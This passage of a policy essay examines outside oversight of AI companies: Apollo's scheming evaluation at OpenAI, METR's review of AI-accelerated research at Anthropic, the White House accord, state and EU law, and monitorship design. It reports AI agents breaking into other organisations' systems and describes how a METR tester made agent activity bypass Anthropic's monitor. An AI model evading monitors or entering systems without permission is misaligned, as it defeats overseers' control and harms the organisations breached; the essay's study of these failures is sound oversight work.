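But the right is limited. If an evaluator reports that OpenAI withheld the records of a safety test, readers still don't know whether the model passed. The report can make the company look secretive, which may be enough to get the records released if journalists and legislators are paying attention, but probably not otherwise.

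### Is OpenAI's access too narrow?

Apollo used this right within three weeks of the announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended, and was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking. They had not reached an agreement as of December 5.

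Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo joined anyway, presumably hoping to get more access later.

The size of the problem depends on what Apollo is supposed to find out. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build more advanced models:

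- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests found no tendency toward subversion.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it.

OpenAI's announcement asked Apollo to judge all four claims, in two stages. Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo judge the first claim, although another part of the same training might have rewarded the wrong behavior. Apollo would learn almost nothing from them about the third claim, which requires records of how the model behaved when OpenAI's staff used it. If Meinke has described the offer accurately, Apollo could work honestly for four months and still be unable to judge most of what OpenAI asked it to. Chen's reference to "initial" access suggests that OpenAI may provide more in the second stage.

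Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Conversations with OpenAI's researchers had helped METR in this way during the Hugging Face investigation.

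OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review.

A company with secrets worth billions of dollars can reasonably start with a small pilot, and no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. But Altman promised employee-like access, and most jobs would be difficult if employees could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages. OpenAI would have attracted less criticism if Altman had promised a limited pilot in September.

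### What did METR find at Anthropic?

METR's first big assessment after joining Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. This matters because a company that uses its models to help build better ones might develop them faster than anyone can check whether they are safe.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

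Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out, which is a clear benefit of giving outsiders access.

On November 5, METR published two documents. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

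In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

AI alone need not have doubled the rate of progress for this to be true. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 2, and the effects of AI and other causes, such as more computing power or staff, simply add together. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, it would have raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2 on its own.

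Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other companies speed up their research. METR used its right to disclose the gaps and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it. METR also said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so it matters more that other researchers can't examine it.

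Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than most, because publishing the evidence could make the problem worse if it explains how to make AI research go twice as fast. But the same reasoning would let a company hide the evidence whenever outsiders find something alarming about its research methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat this test. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgment without publishing any secrets.

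### Did Anthropic change anything?

Anthropic has accepted METR's findings, but there is no good evidence that it has changed its practices because of them. A British House of Commons committee wrote to the company about the assessment on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and acknowledged that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

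Anthropic has slowed down in some ways. On December 4, EconoTimes reported that the company had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and had introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research. The wait gives the company some time to examine the model before it helps build the next one.

These steps fit METR's findings well, but METR may not have caused them. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, two months before METR published, and White linked the company's voluntary steps to Amodei's principles for AI legislation, not to any recommendation by METR. METR may have strengthened the case for these steps inside the company, or Anthropic might have taken them anyway.

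The effect outside the company is easier to see. METR's report gave legislators a figure to ask about, and NPR reported that the report had raised concern among researchers and led to calls for new regulation.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges made four main criticisms.

The most serious objection to METR's independence concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argued that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with relationships this close.

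METR also has financial links to AI companies. It accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program's money came from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspected that Coefficient's money was always meant for METR but admitted having no proof.

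Gyges also thought METR was far too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom worked on evaluations, compared with Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, so Gyges considered Amodei's comparison with banking badly misleading.

METR has partly agreed with this for years. It said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Anthropic also makes a more modest claim than the one Gyges attributes to Amodei. It says evaluators make its accountability easier to verify, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

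The financial criticism seems weaker than the personal one. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the $10 million from RAND is part of that, it is about 14% of the total, so METR could survive without it. The money could also pay for a larger team, although METR has many other projects and few people have the right skills. Even HSBC's far larger monitoring team reportedly missed an investigation inside the bank, so a team of six will miss things at Anthropic.

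The November reports, published after Gyges wrote, are some evidence against the claim that METR will protect its friends. METR contradicted Anthropic on whether the company might have crossed a warning threshold, criticized the wording of its public statement, and told readers how much evidence was missing. But Amodei had already said publicly that AI was speeding up AI development, so METR's findings supported an argument he wanted to make. A harder test will come when METR finds something Anthropic's leaders would much rather keep quiet.

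Critics are still right that Anthropic can remove METR at any time. Friendly relations may make removal less likely, and staff will probably tell more to evaluators they know and trust. But these friendships could also make the evaluators slower to publish something that would get a friend fired.

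## Who can make an AI company act on an outsider's findings?

In the United States, almost nobody outside an AI company can make it fix a fault an evaluator has found. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves repairs to the company's own managers and directors. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but a company can ignore the auditor's recommendations without breaking the law. The European Commission has stronger powers, but they are too new to judge.

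Finding a fault takes access and skill, and METR already has a good deal of both at Anthropic. Getting it fixed also requires someone who can penalize the company for doing nothing, often a different person from the one who found it. Standard Chartered's monitor discovered that the bank's software was failing to flag suspicious payments, but New York's regulator fined the bank $300 million.

### What did six companies promise the White House?

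On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

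The accord is two pages long, including the signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to four things:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
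- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed known problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The promise about hacking followed embarrassing disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident.

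The auditor's job under the accord ends with an assessment. Only the company's own people are responsible for making sure repairs happen, and the directors' power to insist on them varies between companies. Two state attorneys general negotiated terms that let OpenAI's safety committee halt a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him too often.

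The voluntary White House AI safety accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Some of the promises also required little change, because the companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

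### What do the December deadlines settle?

The September text had no dates. On December 3 the six companies met officials and agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
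| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The last commitment is the weakest because the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). It is also the only one of the five that involves people with authority over the chief executive.

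The dates make it easy to check whether each company has hired someone, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could appoint an auditor by December 31 and not receive an audit for years. The companies have not publicly settled what the auditor may see, who counts as independent, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. Anthropic might reasonably present either METR or Accenture as its auditor, although the two differ greatly in their access and financial ties to the company. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so the first auditors may be checking controls against rules that are only a few weeks old.

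A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and runs the accord's working group with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government about security breaches and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

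On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about February 12, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

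These officials have informal leverage because the federal government is a large customer for AI, and a president can embarrass a company or push for legislation. But they can use this leverage whenever they like, and a company may worry more about its relations with the administration than about its auditor's findings. The government has no formal power over releases. Under an order Trump signed in June, companies can give security agencies early access to their models, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

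### What do state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. The laws mainly apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish their safety rules, summarize their risk assessments and report serious incidents. Only the Illinois law also requires an outside audit, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". The three laws are nearly identical in most other respects, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

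California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach, but it also creates an AI office inside NYDFS, the regulator that appointed Standard Chartered's monitor, so New York will have staff who know what a monitor can do.

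Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. These rules would stop the crudest kinds of influence, but the company can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. The law also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the company other services, as Promontory did at Standard Chartered.

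The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. The access clause does not mention interviews with employees, who were an important source for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The law's protection for whistleblowers has a similar gap. It covers safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to the outside auditor. An OpenAI employee in Tomek Korbak's position might therefore be safer talking to the attorney general than to the auditor.

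Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Even if the state asks for the report, it is legally entitled only to a redacted version. TD Bank's monitor, by contrast, reports to both prosecutors and the bank.

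### What follows a bad audit in Illinois?

The Illinois attorney general can sue a company that skips the audit, misleads the public, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own published safety rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that the audit rule covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $3 million in just over two days, and the largest companies take it in far faster. Wells Fargo's growth cap probably cost the bank far more than these penalties would.

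An AI company in Illinois faces no penalty for rejecting its auditor's recommendations and doesn't have to reply to them. TD Bank, by contrast, has to answer its monitor's recommendations.

The audit also measures the company mainly against its own safety rules. The law requires the rules to cover ten subjects, including the risks of models the company uses only internally, but leaves most of the content to the company. A company with vague rules could pass more easily than one with strict rules. PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy controls had the same weakness.

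Incident reports may not fill the gap. Most of the incidents a company must report involve death, injury or enormous damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe by doing so. OpenAI could have disputed at length whether the break-in met that test.

### Do European rules require outside evaluation?

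The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models, but their own staff can do the testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. Companies that sign a code of practice the EU published in 2025 also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

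The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to act on a bad finding. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

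| Rules | Is an outside audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who sees the report? | What can follow a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, with no date for finishing it | The company | The board committee | The committee is supposed to ensure a repair |
| California's SB 53 | No | – | – | A fine of up to $1 million if the company broke its own safety rules |
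| New York's RAISE Act | No | – | – | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations of the law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The company | The company in full, the state and the public with redactions | The same fines as in New York, but none for rejecting advice |
| EU's AI Act | No, but the Commission can order an evaluation | The Commission, if it orders one | The Commission | An order to reduce the risk, limits on the model, or a fine of up to 3% of revenue |

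### Where could a finding get stuck?

Suppose a company promises in its published safety rules that software monitors every AI agent its staff use. An outside auditor finds that a fifth of the agents run on rented computers the software doesn't cover. Closing the gap would take two months and delay the company's next model.

Under the accord, the auditor might never discover the gap, because the company could leave the rented computers out of the auditor's contract. If the auditor does find it, the report goes to the board committee. Managers may tell the committee that the agents on those computers do only routine work and that they will extend the monitor after the launch. The directors can insist on an immediate repair, or they can accept this answer without having to tell anyone outside the company. The task force could ask about the gap, but it would first have to know there was a problem.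 The auditor could resign or speak publicly, if the contract allows it.

The same finding would go further under the Illinois law. The company could not easily refuse to show the auditor its monitoring records, since the auditor would need them to check a promise in the company's safety rules. The auditor would describe the gap in the report and recommend closing it, unless the auditor judged it too small to be a "material" deviation.

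The company would then prepare the public copy. It could justifiably remove the details of the gap in its monitoring, because they could help a hacker, and explain only that it had withheld a security weakness. The attorney general would receive the same redacted copy and would have to decide whether to investigate, perhaps from one vague sentence. If the state sued and won, the company would pay up to $1 million. The law's penalty section provides for fines but not for an order to close the gap. If delaying the launch would cost more than the fine, the company could save money by launching on time and paying the fine.

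The finding is still more likely to lead to a fix in Illinois than under the accord alone. Journalists and legislators can ask about a redacted paragraph, and most companies don't want to lose a lawsuit over a broken safety promise, even if the fine is small. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so the company could not keep telling customers that it monitored every agent.

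### Is it better to begin with promises?

Companies can carry out a promise faster than legislators can put a law into effect. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first required audit. AI models may change a great deal in that time.

Voluntary audits are also easier to change as auditors and companies learn what works. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety. Deutscher mentions one early attempt, a framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. If Transluce finds that six weeks at OpenAI is too short, the two can change the contract for their next assessment, whereas a mistake in a statute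 may last until legislators have time to correct it.

People who can do the work are also scarce. METR, for example, is already dividing its small staff between Anthropic and OpenAI. If a law required a deep audit of every large developer at once, much of the work would probably go to big consulting firms that were still learning the subject. Such a rush can be expensive, as it was in the foreclosure review.

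These are good reasons to start with a voluntary arrangement but not to rely on one for long. The companies signed while the Hugging Face break-in was in the news, and they may be less willing to pay for a painful repair in a quieter year. A voluntary accord also does not bind a developer that refuses to sign. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, wrote that the administration's usual defense is that AI companies can police themselves. American nuclear operators policed themselves with some success, but INPO showed every chief executive the others' scores, and the NRC could close a plant. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but they have not agreed to show one another their audit reports.

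Some of the companies seem willing to accept binding rules. MultiState reports that OpenAI supports the states' common approach as the basis for a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. Congress might therefore override them before the first Illinois audit. The Illinois law already lets a developer follow a federal rule instead if Illinois recognizes it as equivalent. To be equivalent, the federal rule must, among other things, require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The accord imposes no requirements, so it would not qualify.

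## Which design features give outsiders influence?

Outsiders have the most influence when ignoring them would hurt the company and when they can see its work without asking permission each time. Most other features that researchers recommend help protect these two conditions. Nobody can say exactly how much each feature contributes, because the Gujarat experiment changed several at once and the other cases involve very different companies. Some of the people proposing designs for AI also work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, so they would gain if companies adopted their ideas.

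### Who appoints, removes and pays the outsider?

An outsider who could lose the job over a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggested that a special committee choose a board's first members and that the board choose later ones. Removing a member would require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and an unwelcome decision would not be a valid reason. They wrote three years before the first embedded evaluation of an AI company and drew heavily on the example of Meta's Oversight Board.

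Such rules might have protected TEPCO's committee and the councils at Google and Twitter, all of which the companies dissolved. But an advisor the company chooses can still be tough on it. Ford and Hess's *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* reports that Bristol-Myers Squibb hired Frederick Lacey, a former judge, as an advisor before he became its monitor. Lacey later recommended that the company dismiss the chief executive who had hired him. By then he also reported to prosecutors, which probably mattered more than who had first chosen him.

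Ford and Hess want the company and the government to agree on a monitor. A company with too much say may pick someone friendly, while prosecutors may pick a former colleague or someone who can't work with the company. Evaluators also need protection from lawsuits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe AI models risk legal threats or losing their access. The main drawback of job security is that it also makes a lazy or incompetent outsider hard to remove.

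The best evidence on payment still comes from Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly once a central pool paid them and others checked their work. Banning monitors from later work for the company does not fully substitute for independent payment because, as Ford and Hess point out, a monitor who sees the company's managers every day may still start to treat the company as a client.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for urgent research into alternatives to payment by the audited company. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that level with so few possible clients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes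 a common fund to pay evaluators, whose administrator would also choose a second evaluator if the company disputed a finding. Somebody would have to run the fund and keep the AI companies from controlling it.

### How broad should the mandate be?

At BP and PG&E, the next disaster came from a part of the business outside the original mandate. But a broad mandate is expensive. The monitor at the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey could investigate any alleged wrongdoing, and billed $5.8 million after six months, more than the university had allegedly overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance program.

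Ford and Hess sort monitors into four roles. An Advisor suggests improvements, an Auditor checks that the promised controls exist, an Associate also looks for the causes of the misconduct and works with managers to fix them, and an Autocrat has sweeping powers over the company. They think an Associate is most likely to produce lasting reform where misconduct is widespread. But the company wants a cheap review, the prosecutor wants to close the case, and the monitor wants to write a credible report, so all three can be satisfied with an Auditor. Vague agreements make it easier to settle for that role. Of two monitors with similar written duties, one considered the company's culture part of the job and the other hardly knew what "culture" meant.

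Ford and Hess would therefore put a basic work plan into the settlement. *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by Duke law professor Veronica Root Martinez, gives Volkswagen as an example of a broader mandate. After the company cheated on diesel emissions tests, its monitor had to address the culture behind the deception as well as the technical rules. A cheaper compromise is to start with a narrow mandate and let the outsider follow a serious finding into other parts of the company.

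### What does access without permission add?

Outsiders with direct access can test a safeguard instead of reading about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the software that Anthropic used to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity bypass the monitor, and a bug had left some helper agents unmonitored. METR thought some of the flaws would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

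Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that the company explain any refusal. Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator decide what it needs, as long as an oversight body finds the request proportionate. If the company still refused, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Kalkar and colleagues would at least let the evaluator report that there was too little evidence to judge, so a company could not pass by hiding the problem.

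These rules help only if the outsider knows what to ask for, and HSBC's monitor reportedly did not. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking random samples of a company's records, which would also guard against the kind of selection that initially limited METR's view of the Hugging Face incident.

Surprise visits are another safeguard, and might have let INPO's reviewers catch the operators sleeping at Peach Bottom. But such visits are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to vet evaluators and set up secure computers. Deep access also increases the risk of leaking valuable secrets, and testing live systems can set off false alarms and take up engineers' time.

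### Can employees speak freely?

Employees know about problems that nobody has written down. Some of the monitors Ford and Hess interviewed saw no need to talk to anyone below senior management, although senior managers tend to have a rosier view of a company's ethics than their staff do. Others visited branch offices without warning, so that managers could not prepare employees for the interviews.

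A reporting hotline is a poor substitute for these conversations. Employees often stay silent because they fear punishment or expect nothing to change. One lawyer who later became a monitor took a rarely used hotline as a sign of a healthy culture, but the compliance consultants Ford and Hess interviewed disagreed.

Contact is protected only if an employee can approach the outsider without a manager finding out. Apollo's current terms at OpenAI don't meet this condition for anyone who is not on the approved list. Charnock and colleagues warn that private contact may lead employees to reveal unrelated secrets, or to move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't see them. Clear written rules about what employees may share would reduce the first risk.

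### How much should outsiders publish?

Publishing an outsider's findings puts pressure on the company and lets the public judge the outsider. When Bristol-Myers Squibb's monitorship ended in June 2007, Lacey's public summary praised its "outstanding global compliance program". That September, the company agreed to pay more than $500 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, and some of the misconduct had occurred during the monitorship. If Lacey's summary had been secret, few people could have compared his praise with the misconduct.

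Confidentiality can help monitors get information from employees, though. One monitor told Ford and Hess that employees were much more willing to talk if the report would not end up on the front page of a newspaper's business section. This is a good reason to withhold employees' names, but not to hide whether the company fixed its problems.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions of the evaluator's report. The company and an oversight body would get everything, an arbitrator would get the parts relevant to a dispute, and the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, concluded and could not assess. Charnock and colleagues want a more detailed public report, published at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information from it, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Even under this rule, Anthropic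 could have withheld much of METR's best evidence in November as sensitive.

### What happens if the company says no?

Requiring a company to answer recommendations makes it harder for managers to drop them quietly. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company put one senior employee in charge of its response and publish a plan and regular progress reports. But Meta must answer its Oversight Board's recommendations, and it still closed some without meeting the board's tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator retest each repair and keep unresolved problems on the record. These measures add work for both sides, and managers may favor recommendations that are easy to finish.

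Penalties matter more, but Jennings (2021) argues in *Follow-up Enforcement* that prosecutors reward companies at the wrong time. A company facing a $100 million penalty might pay only $60 million because it has promised new training and controls. It keeps the $40 million discount whether or not the training works. To take the discount back, prosecutors would have to detect new violations, get approval inside their own agency and respect the company's contractual rights. Their main threat is to revive the original case, but as with HSBC, that is usually too drastic to carry out. Jennings cites an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found 38 companies that faced another criminal case after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Only seven suffered any consequences for breaking the agreement.

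Jennings would give credit only for results. The company and the authority would agree on objectives, the company would make and adjust its repairs, and the discount would depend on a later assessment. Wells Fargo's growth cap worked roughly this way.

This approach leaves a company uncertain about its final penalty for years. If the danger is a rare disaster, the assessment would also have to rely on more frequent events, such as overdue inspections or failed alarm tests.

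### Who is qualified, and how long should they stay?

The US Justice Department gave Congress a list of 40 monitors in 2008. Thirty were former government employees, including 23 former prosecutors. In 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog described the same preference for lawyers, even where the original failure was in engineering or finance, and recommended mixed teams. The Baker Panel's experts in hazardous industries saw that low injury rates were misleading BP's managers, a problem that a team of lawyers could easily have missed.

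The drawback of choosing experts is that most have worked in the industry. Kalkar and colleagues warn that AI evaluators and AI companies' staff often share friends and beliefs about risk, so they may overlook the same things. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left an AI company could do narrow technical tasks for an audit but not lead it.

Professional standards could help, but they are limited. Morford's 2008 memo covers monitors' independence and duties, but monitoring is still a largely unregulated profession. For AI, the AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing their expertise and independence, though no AI company has to use designated evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects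 the auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

A longer stay gives an outsider time to understand the company and check repairs. The study of 193 settlements found only weak signs that longer monitorships had more lasting effects, but HSBC's unfinished reforms show the danger of a fixed end date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by keeping at least two inspectors at every American nuclear plant. But outsiders who stay for years may grow too friendly with the staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest either replacing them regularly, which wastes some of what they have learned, or having colleagues from outside the company review their findings.

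Somebody also has to check the company after the outsider leaves, because violations tended to return to roughly their earlier level. Some civil regulators told Ford and Hess that they pass monitors' reports to their own inspectors, who use them to plan later visits. Prosecutors have no such inspectors. Later checks cost money and keep a reformed company under suspicion, but a small random sample would probably catch a serious relapse.

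### How do the main cases compare?

The table leaves out payment because the company paid, directly or indirectly, in most of these cases. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Outsider | Could the company end the arrangement? | Mandate | Access | Public findings? | Cost of refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP's refinery expert | Yes | Five refineries | Repeated visits | Yes | Bad publicity, questions from directors | Better systems, late repairs |
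| PG&E's court monitor | No | Gas, later also power lines | Inspected lines itself | Partly, through the judge | Breach of probation | Faults found, but more deadly fires |
| INPO | No single operator could | Most of a plant's work | Full review about every two years | No | Peer pressure, higher premiums | Probably faster improvement |
| TEPCO's committee | Yes | Safety culture and communication | Site visits | Yes | Bad publicity | Franker admissions, then security failures |
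| HSBC's monitor | No | Money laundering controls | Broad on paper, blocked in some countries | No | Prosecution, which was unlikely | More staff and better systems, but missed payments |
| Wells Fargo's reviewers | Not while the order lasted | Governance and risk | – | – | No growth | Better systems after seven years |
| Gujarat's reassigned auditors | No | Pollution readings | Three visits a year | No | Possible closure for the worst polluters | Honest reports, less pollution |
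| Meta's Oversight Board | Only by ending its funding | Posts and rules | Questions that Meta could refuse | Yes | None for rejecting advice | Some better rules |
| Axon's ethics board | Yes | Ethics of new products | What Axon shared | Yes | Bad publicity, resignations | No face recognition for about six years |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Not easily | Safety and security | Apparently through OpenAI's staff | No | A blocked release | Two requested delays |
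| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Risk assessments | Close to an employee's | Yes, with redactions | None | No change clearly due to METR |

The size of the penalty alone does not explain the results. HSBC and PG&E faced threats that were severe on paper, but Wells Fargo faced a penalty that its regulator could keep in place. Axon's ethics board got a clear result without any formal power.

### Rewriting a weak charter

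Suppose an invented AI company called Larkfield sets up a safety council after one of its agents breaks into a customer's computers. Its lawyers write a charter of ten short clauses, none of which covers what happens after the council closes. Here is each clause with a stronger replacement.

1. "The chief executive appoints and replaces members" becomes "The independent directors appoint members. They may remove a member only for serious misconduct, and must publish the reason." The chief executive could then no longer get rid of a member over an awkward report.

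2. "Larkfield sets the council's budget each year" becomes "Larkfield keeps three years of funding in a trust and tops it up every year. Members do no other work for Larkfield until two years after they leave." With a yearly payment, the public would learn if Larkfield, like Meta, was losing interest, while the council still had money to respond.

3. "The council advises on matters that Larkfield refers to it" becomes "The council may examine any work that could cause serious harm, including models that Larkfield uses only internally, and may follow a finding anywhere in the company." This would stop Larkfield from steering the council away from its next accident.

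4. "Larkfield provides the information it considers relevant" becomes "The council has the same access as Larkfield's own risk assessors and receives a monthly list of all internal safety investigations. An independent arbitrator settles disputes within ten days." The list is for problems that the council would not know to ask about.

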